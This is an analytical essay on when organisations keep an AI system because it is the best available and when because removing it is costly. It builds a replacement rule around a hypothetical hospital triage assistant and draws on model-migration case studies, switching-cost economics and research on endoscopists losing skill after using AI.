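# Keeping an AI System Because It Is Best, and Keeping It Because It Is Costly to Remove

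## The decision to keep or replace an AI system

Organisations that use AI systems repeatedly have to decide whether to keep them. They may keep a system because nothing available does the job better, or because removing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, since either way the system stays in place for years. They can lead to different decisions when the system gets worse or something better appears.

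A hypothetical hospital has used an AI triage assistant in its emergency department for four years. The assistant reads the notes that a nurse types at the front desk and suggests how soon each patient needs a doctor. Every spring the hospital tests rival products on the past year's cases, and the assistant performs best. In a second version of the example, a newer product sorts the same patients more accurately and the head of the department knows it, but the hospital renews the old licence because switching would mean months of work on the records system and new training for eighty nurses. In both versions the director can truthfully tell the board that the hospital still uses the assistant after four years. But if someone offered to make the switch overnight and for free, the hospital would accept only in the second version.

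The assistant is the incumbent, meaning the AI system that an organisation or person already uses for a task. An alternative is whatever could do the task instead, such as another AI system, ordinary software, or nurses working without either. Merit is how well a system serves its users' purposes, net of running costs, compared with the alternatives. Removal cost is the one-off cost of switching from the incumbent to the alternative. It excludes the loss of anything the incumbent does better, which already counts under merit. Retention on merit means keeping a system that the organisation would keep even if removal were free, while retention for removal cost means keeping one that it would replace in that case. Roughly, replacement is worthwhile when the gain in merit exceeds the removal cost.

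People tend to treat long use as a sign of quality. In five studies by the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall, participants thought better of a policy, a painting or a tree when they believed it had been around for longer, as Newswise's *Longer is Better?* reports. This inference is shaky in medicine. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after deployment. It cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used at hundreds of US hospitals. When a large academic centre checked the model, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a health system whose committees keep monitoring each tool after launch,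 and which has replaced some tools with better ones and retired others. Four years of use in that system would be real evidence of merit.

Market figures are ambiguous in the same way. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) repeats an estimate that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. The figures could look the same whether customers stayed because they were satisfied or because leaving was too expensive.

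### What removal cost consists of

The cost of removing an AI system can include rebuilding integrations and prompts, re-testing behaviour, recertification, moving data and memory, retraining staff, running two systems in parallel, contract penalties, and users' distress.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, counts among the costs of leaving an AI provider the credentials and access policies for its tools, the links to third-party applications, and libraries of prompts (written instructions to the model) that suit one model's behaviour. *Prompt Migration*, by Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), describes how Tursio, a company whose search product turns plain-English questions into database queries, had to rewrite its prompts when it changed models. The prompts passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, the model for which staff had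 written them. They passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, and the failures were enough to break the automated release process. Staff rewrote the prompts with explicit formatting rules and worked examples, which brought the pass rate on GPT-4.1 back to 100%. OpenAI set the timing of these changes, giving a year's notice that it would shut down GPT-4-32k and three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview, to which Tursio had moved.

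Re-testing can be the larger part of replacing a model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model near the end of its supported life, in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven models passed the company's vetting for bias, privacy, licensing and hosting cost. Three assessors marked 146 answers by hand to check how far the team could trust its automatic scoring. The team rejected two open-weight models from OpenAI because they could not reliably produce the output format the product needs, and rejected others for their accuracy, speed or style. The main replacement, Qwen3-32B, was cheaper than Haiku and answered correctly more often, by about 10 percentage points on the company's own test questions (with a 90% interval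 from 4 to 16).

Verint learned that a better and cheaper alternative existed during a migration that the supplier had forced on it. Finding out whether an alternative is better takes much of the same testing as moving to it. An organisation that puts off this testing may not learn that its current system has fallen behind.

Recertification means getting a regulator or a network's owner to approve the system again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a new submission for some changes to the AI in a medical device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), if the agency has accepted a manufacturer's plan of future changes, the manufacturer need not file again for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). On military networks, a replacement system can wait 12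 to 18 months for approval, according to the head of one US government contractor, as reported by Air Force Times.

An incumbent also accumulates data that the alternative lacks. The triage assistant may hold four years of nurses' corrections, and a chatbot may hold a user's conversation history. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that stored memory makes leaving a provider more expensive even as the price of using models falls. Moving that memory to a new model can also change how the model behaves. In the experiments of *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model verified its work less after taking over the working history of a related 4-billion-parameter model, falling almost to the smaller model's level. The effect was weaker for some behaviours in web-search tasks.

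Staff have to learn the new system and unlearn the old one. When the US Defense Department ordered Anthropic's Claude off its classified networks in March 2026, a source close to the contractor Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping the models was simple but retraining people was slow. Users had learned by trial and error which of Claude's outputs to double-check, and the magazine expected them to keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The nurses in the invented hospital might know that their assistant underrates abdominal pain in elderly patients, but that knowledge would help little with a product that makes different mistakes.

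A careful hospital would run both products side by side for a few months before switching the old one off, and would pay for two licences and for the time nurses spend comparing results. There is sometimes a case for keeping the old model longer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests a fallback that sends a question back to the old model when the new one seems likely to get it wrong, which requires keeping both models available.

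Contract penalties are simpler. A hospital that signed for five years and leaves after four may still owe the fifth year's fee. The terms on what a customer may take when it leaves can matter as much as the fee. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubts that many AI contracts contain much about how far customers can extract their data, models and agents. He advises buyers to plan their exit while they write the contract.

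Distress matters most when users have grown attached to a system. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot every evening for a year may grieve when the company replaces it, even if the new one is better by every measure the user would accept. That grief is a removal cost. If the old chatbot was better company, however, losing that advantage is a question of merit.

Still, removal cost is not high everywhere. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that firms can change AI model suppliers more easily than they can change business software such as SAP's, because several suppliers offer comparable models and the firm's own code stays portable. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. At Verint, the team tried several ways of adapting the old prompt to one of the new models,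 Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but none worked clearly better than the unchanged prompt.

Taboga also gives figures for OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch models. The closed models of the four leading US laboratories fell from 62% of its traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Those laboratories' traffic nearly tripled over the same months, so much of the change came from new demand that went to other models, and the fall does not prove that customers left in large numbers.

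### Why replacing a language model differs from replacing ordinary software

A programmer who replaces a software library can check the new one against a documented interface. If it accepts the same inputs and returns the specified outputs, it will mostly work, and if it does not, the program usually fails in an obvious way. A language model accepts any text, so a prompt written for the old model runs on the new one without an error, and problems appear later in the new model's behavior.

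Tursio's failures show how this happens. Users of its product often ask how some quantity has changed "over time", and a useful answer lists the results in date order. The old prompts did not specify that order. GPT-4-32k used it anyway, but GPT-4.1 did not. OpenAI had warned of such problems in its guide to GPT-4.1, because the newer model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated ones. Many users would count that as an improvement, but it broke prompts that had relied on the older model to infer what they left out.

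Replacing the model while keeping the same prompts can change results substantially, for better or worse. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used language models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human judges. They held the prompts fixed and changed only the model. With a prompt called UMBRELA, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade exactly 55.8% of the time on one standard test collection, while the newer GPT-5 mini matched it 35.6% of the time. With EXAM, a method that breaks the judgement into a set of questions, the same change of model raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

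Whether GPT-5 mini is the better judge thus depends on the instructions it gets. If an alternative system does worse than the incumbent on prompts written for the incumbent, some of the gap may disappear once someone rewrites the prompts. The test result therefore reflects both how good the alternative is and how hard the incumbent is to remove.

A system with a better average score can also make new errors that the average hides. Sheng and Lu study "negative flips", which are questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor gets wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, a Qwen2.5 model chose the blue whale, the correct answer according to the test, but its Qwen3 successor chose the howler monkey. Similarly, a hospital's replacement system may be right more often overall but fail on a kind of patient that the current system handles well, and the staff will have stopped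 checking the system's answers for those patients.

Keeping the same AI system does not eliminate the need to re-test it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers change a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach it. The system's behaviour can therefore change even if the organisation never replaces it. Since some re-testing is necessary with any hosted language model, only the additional re-testing is a cost of switching.

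### Structural risk, and the claim about removal cost

Discussions of danger from AI long divided it into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out a great deal, because both categories look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how existing incentives and surroundings shape decisions about the technology. A structural risk comes from how incentives and institutions interact, rather than from a single accident or misuse. One sign of such a risk is that replacing any one person with someone more careful or better-intentioned would barely reduce it.

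Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Other engineers in their jobs would have felt the same pressure.

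The hospital that keeps its second-best assistant has had no accident, and nobody there has misused anything. Each person involved may be making a sensible decision. If this is dangerous, the danger is presumably structural. One claim about such risk relies on the distinction between the two reasons for keeping a system, and says that keeping it is a structural risk only when the reason is that it is costly to remove.

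The claim has two parts, and each needs its own argument because either could be true while the other is false. The first part is that keeping AI systems because they are costly to remove is a structural risk. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) gives a version of the reasoning in an economic model, where the cost of switching weakens what customers can achieve by monitoring a vendor. A customer who finds a fault but cannot afford to leave has little leverage to get the vendor to fix it. The second part is that keeping AI systems because they are the best available is not a structural risk, since an organisation that would drop its system as soon as a better one appeared is still in charge of the choice. The thesis of gradual disempowerment, that people could lose their influence over society through many individually reasonable handovers of work to AI, directly challenges this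 reasoning.

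## The rule for keeping a system, and the four cases it produces

Whether to replace a system depends on how a yearly gain compares with a one-off cost. Let v_I be the value that the incumbent produces in a year, net of its running costs, and v_A the value that the best alternative would produce. The difference, v_A − v_I, is the merit gap, which is negative while the incumbent is the best system available. Let H be the horizon, meaning the number of years over which the organisation expects to benefit from a change, and let C be the removal cost. An organisation that wants the most value over its horizon should replace the incumbent only if

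(v_A − v_I) × H > C

Suppose the triage assistant is worth 100,000 dollars a year to the hospital, a rival product would be worth 130,000, and switching would cost 80,000. Over two years the rival would produce an extra 60,000, which is less than the cost of switching, so the hospital should keep its assistant. Over four years the extra value is 120,000, and the hospital should switch. The two options break even after two years and eight months (80,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 2.67 years).

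The products are the same in both calculations, so the choice of horizon decides the outcome. A department head who expects to leave in two years may use a short horizon even though the hospital will be treating patients for decades. The life of the replacement also limits the horizon. If a hospital moves to a model like GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI soon withdrew, the benefits have little time to outweigh the work of switching. Fast progress in AI can therefore favor either keeping or replacing a system, because it widens merit gaps but shortens each replacement's useful life.

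The rule treats a dollar in year three as equal to a dollar today. If the hospital discounts future gains by 10% a year, three years of an extra 30,000 are worth about 74,600 instead of 90,000, and a switch that looked worthwhile no longer is. The rule also assumes the two yearly values are known, although people often disagree about how to measure merit.

According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, companies usually add a new AI laboratory to the suppliers they have, and rarely substitute one for another. Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, even though few teams changed provider in a given year. It is therefore best to apply the rule to one task at a time, because buying a second model for programming does not replace the one used in customer service.

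### The three zones

The removal cost divided by the horizon, C/H, is the yearly advantage a rival needs before switching pays. For the hospital with a two-year horizon, C/H is 40,000. If no rival is worth more than 100,000 a year, the hospital keeps its assistant on merit. If the best rival is worth between 100,000 and 140,000, the hospital keeps the assistant because removing it costs too much. If the best rival is worth more than 140,000, the hospital replaces the assistant. With a four-year horizon, C/H is 20,000, and the hospital replaces the assistant once a rival is worth more than 120,000.

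Taboga similarly concludes that switching costs may slow customers from changing AI providers, but that they do change when the difference in price and performance is large enough. Lindy's reported move to DeepSeek would be an example.

If removal costs nothing, the middle zone disappears. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, work largely with this case. They model when an organisation should give a task to an AI system instead of an employee. Each candidate has a yearly cost plus a penalty for risks such as errors, legal exposure or reputational damage. The organisation chooses the candidate with the lower total and switches as soon as the other's total becomes lower. They find that an organisation will not return to the employee once the AI system is cheaper, assuming that the AI system's cost never rises, that the employee's cost and the organisation's constraints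 stay fixed, and that switching costs are negligible.

In the paper's worked example, a professional services firm has 256 analysts, each costing 101,500 dollars a year including the risk penalty, while an AI system costs about 41,000. Suppose, though the paper does not, that switching between an analyst and an AI system costs 60,000 dollars in either direction, and that the firm looks two years ahead. The firm should then replace an analyst only if the system costs less than 71,500 a year, and go back to an analyst only if the system costs more than 131,500. Between those figures, it should keep whichever it already has.

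At 41,000 the firm would still automate the job. But the AI system's yearly cost could then more than triple before the firm had reason to hire an analyst again, whereas with free switching the firm would rehire at 101,500. Banerjee and Singh list switching costs among the changes that could lead an organisation back to the employee, but on its own a cost of moving back makes a return less likely. They also allow a candidate's yearly cost to include implementation. This does not have the same effect as a separate removal cost, because a yearly charge counts against the AI system even after the firm has installed it. The model's answer therefore still does not depend on whether an employee or the AI system does the job now.

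The middle zone widens when the future is uncertain. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, the economist Avinash Dixit (1989) analysed a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. The firm waits to enter until the price exceeds its variable cost plus the interest on the cost of entry. Once in, it stays until the price falls below its variable cost minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between the two trigger prices it carries on as before. Dixit found that this effect, called hysteresis, was significant even when the sunk costs (costs the firm cannot recover) were small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the analysis to a broad class of random processes and proves that the range in which the firm does nothing tends to widen as sunk costs grow. The theory helps explain why firms stay in business for long periods while making operating losses,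 a pattern Dixit (1992) describes in *Investment and Hysteresis*.

A rival worth 145,000 a year is past the 140,000 mark, but the hospital may likewise wait another year to see whether the rival's lead lasts, because reversing a mistaken switch would mean paying a second time. Waiting for this reason also counts as retention for removal cost. If switching were free in both directions, the hospital would take the better product now and switch back later if necessary.

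### Removal cost and forgone merit

A director may say that the triage assistant is hard to remove because patients would wait longer without it. If they would also wait longer with the best alternative, the assistant has more merit than that alternative. The board can't infer the cost of switching from those longer waits.

Counting the lost service as a removal cost leads to wrong decisions, because the rule already subtracts v_I when it calculates the merit gap. On a four-year horizon, the hospital would add 400,000 for the assistant's services to the 80,000 for switching, giving a supposed removal cost of 480,000. A rival would then have to be worth more than 220,000 a year to replace an assistant worth 100,000, when the correct figure is 120,000. This double counting would also classify every good system as "hard to remove", which erases the distinction between the two reasons for keeping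 a system.

Economists usually define switching costs in a way that avoids this. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, writes that they arise whenever a customer makes an investment specific to the current seller and would have to duplicate it for a new one. Learning to use a software package is such an investment. The package's quality does not count as a switching cost, because the customer did not invest in it and cannot duplicate it elsewhere.

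Marketing researchers often use a wider definition. Beatty, Mothersbaugh and Jones (2002), in *Why customers stay*, propose six dimensions of switching costs, the first of which is lost performance. A survey built on that definition could give a product a high switching-cost score simply because customers think it is better than its rivals. *New insights in the moderating effect of switching costs* describes a division closer to the one needed here. "Positive" switching costs are benefits of the current relationship that the customer gives up, such as special treatment, and "negative" ones are burdens such as search time and travel.

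Most positive switching costs belong under merit, but some are removal costs. A loss belongs under merit if it would continue after everyone had settled into the new system. If a supplier answers the hospital's calls faster than any rival would, the hospital loses that benefit every year after it leaves, so the benefit is part of v_I. If the hospital has credits that expire when it leaves, it loses them once, so they belong in C. Extra mistakes during the three months in which nurses learn the new product are also a removal cost, but if the extra mistakes continue after that, the new product has less merit.

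An experiment on AI services shows how one comparison can involve both reasons for keeping a system. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent the same long histories to a DeepSeek model, as the incumbent, and a Qwen model, as the alternative. The incumbent's provider had already processed each history and cached the result, so it charged little to reuse it. The alternative's provider had to process the history from the beginning. For a history of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the request to the alternative cost 2,529% more.

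That premium reflects the value of the incumbent's cache, as Lu and colleagues explain. When neither provider had a cache, the alternative was 44% cheaper. The alternative's provider also stored the history after the first request, so the customer would not pay the full processing charge again while the cache lasted. The charge for building the new cache is therefore a small removal cost. At the list prices in the paper, a history of this length costs about three US cents to process, so a company with a million such histories would pay around 30,000 dollars.

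The delays in the experiment also divide into differences in merit and removal costs. With both caches in place, the incumbent took 1.5 seconds to begin its answer to a 200,000-token request, and the alternative took 41.4 seconds. That difference would recur with every request, so it counts against the alternative's merit. The alternative's first request, without a cache, took 70.6 seconds, and the additional 29 seconds are a removal cost.

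Figures on what customers are willing to pay often combine merit and removal cost. Taboga argues that customers of the US laboratories pay a substantial premium for reliability, for integration and to avoid migration costs. Reliability is merit, and migration is a removal cost. Integration is a removal cost if the customer would have to rebuild a connection that the alternative supports equally well, but it is merit if the alternative cannot support the connection at all.

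### The four cases

An incumbent may or may not be the best system available, and it may be easy or hard to remove. The table shows what the hospital should do in each of these four cases, given a two-year horizon and an assistant worth 100,000 dollars a year.

| | Easy to remove (C = 4,000) | Hard to remove (C = 80,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Best available** (best rival worth 80,000 a year) | Keep it on merit. Switch once a rival is worth more than 102,000. | Keep it on merit. Switch only once a rival is worth more than 140,000. |
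| **Not the best** (best rival worth 130,000 a year) | Replace it. | Keep it for its removal cost. |

While the assistant is the best available, the hospital behaves the same way whether removal is easy or hard. The merit gap is negative, which makes the left side of the rule negative, so no removal cost C of zero or more can change the decision. The assistant wins the spring test and the hospital renews the licence every year, but we can't learn anything about C from either fact.

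The difference appears when the assistant loses its lead. If a rival worth 130,000 comes onto the market, a hospital that can switch for 4,000 does so. A hospital that would have to pay 80,000 renews its licence, and from then on it is keeping the assistant because of the removal cost, although nobody there has made a new decision. In *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, Farrell and Klemperer describe the harm of lock-in as hindering customers from changing suppliers when the suppliers' efficiency changes. Removal cost also tends to grow with use, so a system can become hard to remove while it is still the best.

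The supplier can itself cause the fall in merit by raising its licence fee, because merit is net of running costs and a higher fee lowers v_I. Klemperer describes how sellers commonly offer bargains to win customers, then charge more once those customers face switching costs. In the example, the supplier of the best assistant could raise its yearly fee by almost 22,000 without losing a hospital whose removal cost is 4,000, and by almost 60,000 if the removal cost were 80,000.

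The same retention curve can fit either version of the best-available case. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the OpenRouter marketplace, found that about 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it in the fifth month. Users who started later stayed at much lower rates. The study attributes this difference to the models being the first to solve a problem the early users had, which is a claim about merit. But it adds that these users then built their software and habits around the model, which made switching difficult.

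In several groups of DeepSeek users, the share who were active fell and later rose, so some people had left and come back. *State of AI* suggests that they tried other models and found that DeepSeek suited their work better. If so, switching was not too difficult for them, and merit is the more likely reason they returned.

### Two counterfactual questions

A system's record cannot separate these cases while the system is the best, so one has to ask whether the organisation would keep the system if removal were free, and whether it would remove the system if its merit fell by a given amount.

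Asking whether the organisation would still keep the system if removal were free sets the removal cost, C, to zero in the rule. The answer shows whether the organisation keeps the system because it is best or because it is costly to remove.

For a fall in merit, call the size of the fall d. The merit gap becomes v_A − v_I + d, and the organisation should switch if

d > C/H − (v_A − v_I)

The hospital's assistant is worth 100,000 and the best rival is worth 80,000. If the removal cost is 4,000, the hospital should switch once the assistant's worth falls by more than 22,000. If the removal cost is 80,000, it should switch only after a fall of more than 60,000. In both cases, the first 20,000 is the assistant's lead over its rival. The remaining 2,000 or 40,000 is C/H, the only part that measures how hard the assistant is to remove.

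The size of the imagined fall determines whether the two hospitals would act differently. After a fall of 10,000, both would keep the assistant. After a fall of 30,000, one would replace it and the other would not. After a fall of 70,000, both would replace it. A director who assures the board that the hospital could always drop the assistant should therefore say how bad it would have to become first.

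A system is irremovable when removing it costs so much that it would be kept even after a large fall in merit. Irremovability comes in degrees. If removal costs 300,000 and the horizon is two years, the hospital would do better to keep an assistant that had become worthless than to switch to the rival worth 80,000 a year. If removal costs only 80,000, the hospital would tolerate a large fall in merit but not a total one.

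When a system is both the best and hard to remove, either reason alone is enough to keep it. The hospital would keep the assistant if removal were free, and it would also keep it if the assistant lost its lead over its rival. By definition this is retention on merit, but a board that knows only that label cannot tell whether the hospital would switch if a better product appeared. The board also needs to know whether the hospital would keep the assistant if its merit fell.

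Both questions are about what an organisation would do, which may differ from the reasons its staff give. The director may never have thought about removal cost, because the assistant has won every test. But the cost still exists, and it will affect the decision in the first year the assistant loses.

### Reasons that are neither merit nor removal cost

If every organisation followed the rule, none would keep a system that was worse than a rival and cheap to replace. Some organisations do keep such systems, and neither the system's merit nor the cost of removing it explains why.

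Often nobody has compared the system with anything else. Verint did so only when its supplier forced it to migrate. Skipping the comparison can be sensible. Suppose a proper test of rival products would cost the hospital 15,000 and have a one-in-four chance of finding a product worth 130,000 a year. Over four years, switching to that product would gain 120,000 and cost 80,000, for a net benefit of 40,000. The expected benefit of testing is therefore 10,000, which is less than the test would cost.

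Beatty and colleagues count search and evaluation before a switch among switching costs. Treating them separately is clearer, because the hospital pays for the test before it knows whether it will switch and does not get the money back if it stays. Other organisations have not made even this rough calculation, and they keep the system out of habit or because people favour whatever is already in place.

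Asking whether an organisation would keep its system if removal were free can also mislead when nobody has compared the system with alternatives. An organisation that never looks at alternatives would keep its system even then, so the answer would suggest that it keeps the system on merit, although nobody knows whether the system is any good. The question works only if we imagine an organisation that knows what both the system and its alternative are worth and can choose either one.

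Another common reason for keeping a system is the money already spent on it. Suppose the hospital has spent 300,000 on its assistant since buying it, and the director does not want to waste it. The rule leaves out the 300,000 because that money is gone whichever product the hospital uses next year. Past spending can still help estimate the removal cost. If 50,000 of it went on connecting the assistant to the records system, and a rival would need a similar connection, the hospital should include the cost of the new connection in C, at today's prices. Sunk costs matter in Dixit's theory for a similar reason, because a firm that leaves a market and later returns has to pay the cost of entry again.

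An organisation may also have a legal duty to use a system. If a regional health authority required every emergency department to use the same triage assistant, the hospital would have to keep it even if a rival were better and switching were free. Treating this duty as an infinite removal cost would give the right answer under the rule, but it would hide the remedy. The authority could allow removal by changing the requirement, while no spending by the hospital on integration or training would make removal possible. A contract's termination fee, by contrast, is part of C because the hospital can pay it and leave. Recertification also counts towards C if the hospital can obtain it with enough time and money.

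## What counts as merit

The rule for keeping a system requires yearly values for the incumbent and its best alternative. To estimate them, an evaluator must first decide whose purposes the system should serve, what it competes with and how long the comparison runs. Claims that a product is "the best" often leave at least one of these unspecified, and a different choice can change which product is best.

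### Best for whom, against what, and for how long

How much a system helps can depend on who uses it. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with such software. Among the seven who had done at most 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Among the six more experienced endoscopists, the share went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. On this evidence, a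 clinic whose endoscopists are less experienced is better off with the software, but one with experienced staff has no clear reason to pay for it.

Merit also depends on what the users want from the system. Doctors look for polyps to prevent cancer, so the number of polyps found is only a proxy for merit. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports that much of the extra detection is of very small growths, and that doctors using the software remove roughly 11% to 39% more polyps that were never going to become cancer. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths. A hospital could therefore have the best polyp detector on the market without knowing whether it is the best at preventing cancer. Merit covers only how well the system serves its users' purposes, and harm to other people is a separate question.

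Whether an AI system looks good or bad can depend on the alternative it is compared with. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, report the share of colonoscopies in which doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. The share was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it during the same months, so the AI seems to help. But the share had been 28.4% before the centres introduced AI, and compared with that the AI seems to make things worse. Chance could explain the difference between the AI result and either alternative, but a director who saw only one comparison would think the matter more settled than it is.

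The period of comparison matters when prices or performance change. Suppose a rival triage product provides services worth 160,000 dollars a year to the hospital in the running example. Its supplier charges 40,000 a year for the first two years and 80,000 after that, so its net value is 120,000 a year at first and 80,000 later. The hospital's present assistant has a net value of 100,000 a year throughout. The rival is better by 40,000 over two years, but the assistant is better by 20,000 over five, with a total of 500,000 against 480,000.

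### The equal-start comparison

Some of an incumbent system's merit comes from having been in use. Nurses have corrected its mistakes, engineers have connected it to the records system, and staff know how to read its output. An alternative in its first week has none of this. An equal-start comparison gives the alternative the same data, integration and trained staff as the incumbent, and then compares the two.

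Suppose the hospital's assistant sorts 90% of test cases correctly, and a rival sorts 86% on the day it arrives. After the rival's supplier trains it on the nurses' four years of corrections, it sorts 92%. The assistant's lead came from those corrections. The hospital can pay once to transfer them, so that payment is part of the removal cost, and the rival has more merit.

The comparison is a practical way to test whether an organisation would keep its system if removal were free. If switching were free, the organisation would receive the alternative fully connected and with trained staff, so the comparison should test it in that condition. A cheaper version gives both systems work where the incumbent's history doesn't help, such as patients at a newly opened clinic. This removes the advantage the incumbent gets from its history, but it can't show which system would make better use of that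 history.

The comparison gives a clear answer when money and a few months can supply whatever the alternative lacks. It is harder to apply when nobody can provide what is missing, or when people disagree about what an equal start would be.

### An advantage that depends on stored data

A person who has used the same AI financial adviser for years may get better advice from it than from any new one. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, give the example of an adviser that reminds a user that they regretted impulsive purchases last January. They focus on relationships where the system logs every exchange and the user cannot reconstruct the history without it. In their view, this gives the company behind the system power over the user, even if the company never misuses the records.

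One can argue that the adviser has more merit, because its advice is better today and the user has no reason to care why. Remembering well is also a technical achievement, since the system has to find the right episode among thousands and connect it with the present question. But one can equally argue that the records came from the user, and that any competent adviser would do as well with them. On this view, the user keeps the adviser because switching would mean losing the history.

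To tell whether an incumbent system's advantage is merit, a user can export the history, load it into a rival and ask both for advice. If the rival catches up, the incumbent's lead came from holding the history, which makes it harder to remove but is not merit. If the incumbent is still ahead, it makes better use of the same records, which is merit. However, *New Model, Old Habits* found that an inherited history can also pass on the old model's habits, so the rival may do poorly because of those habits.

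Dorri and Zwick distinguish explicit records, such as logs and user profiles, from learned patterns stored in a model's weights. A supplier can export a log. But if it trained the assistant on the nurses' corrections and then deleted the corrections, what the assistant learned exists only in its weights, which the supplier is unlikely to give to a competitor.

In that situation, two tests for merit give different results. Under the first, a loss that continues after everyone has settled into the new system normally counts under merit, and this loss might be permanent. Under the second, the equal-start comparison, the rival is assumed to have the corrections, so lacking them counts as a removal cost. Suppose the rival would be worth 130,000 a year with the corrections and 90,000 without them, while the assistant is worth 100,000 a year and the other costs of switching are 80,000. Over four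 years, the hospital can value the rival at 90,000 a year, or value it at 130,000 a year and add the lost 160,000 to the removal cost. Either way, it is 120,000 better off keeping the assistant. The decision is the same as long as the hospital counts the loss only once.

The label still matters because it bears on what anyone could do about an advantage. If a law or contract required suppliers to hand over customers' data, an advantage that came from withholding the data would disappear, although neither product had changed. An advantage that came from better retrieval would survive. Dorri and Zwick expect the wider harms of unequal memory to be smaller where the law enforces portability and erasure, though they offer this as a proposition for others to test. It seems best to call an advantage a removal cost when a change in export terms could end it. This test doesn't settle cases where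 the data can't be recovered, or where the user values the shared history itself, as someone attached to a chatbot such as GPT-4o may.

### An advantage that depends on lost skill

If the alternative to an AI system is people working without it, the system can be the better option because those people have become worse at the job. The Polish colonoscopy study is the best-known evidence that this happens.

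The four centres were taking part in a trial called ACCEPT and installed detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation to give doctors time to get used to the software. The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

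Unaided detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

The study was not a randomised experiment, and the centres' workload rose during it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in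 three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues add that detection rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Letters to the journal dispute what the fall means. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might never develop the search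 patterns of a good endoscopist. Budzyń and two colleagues reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that rigorous trials should establish whether the effect is real.

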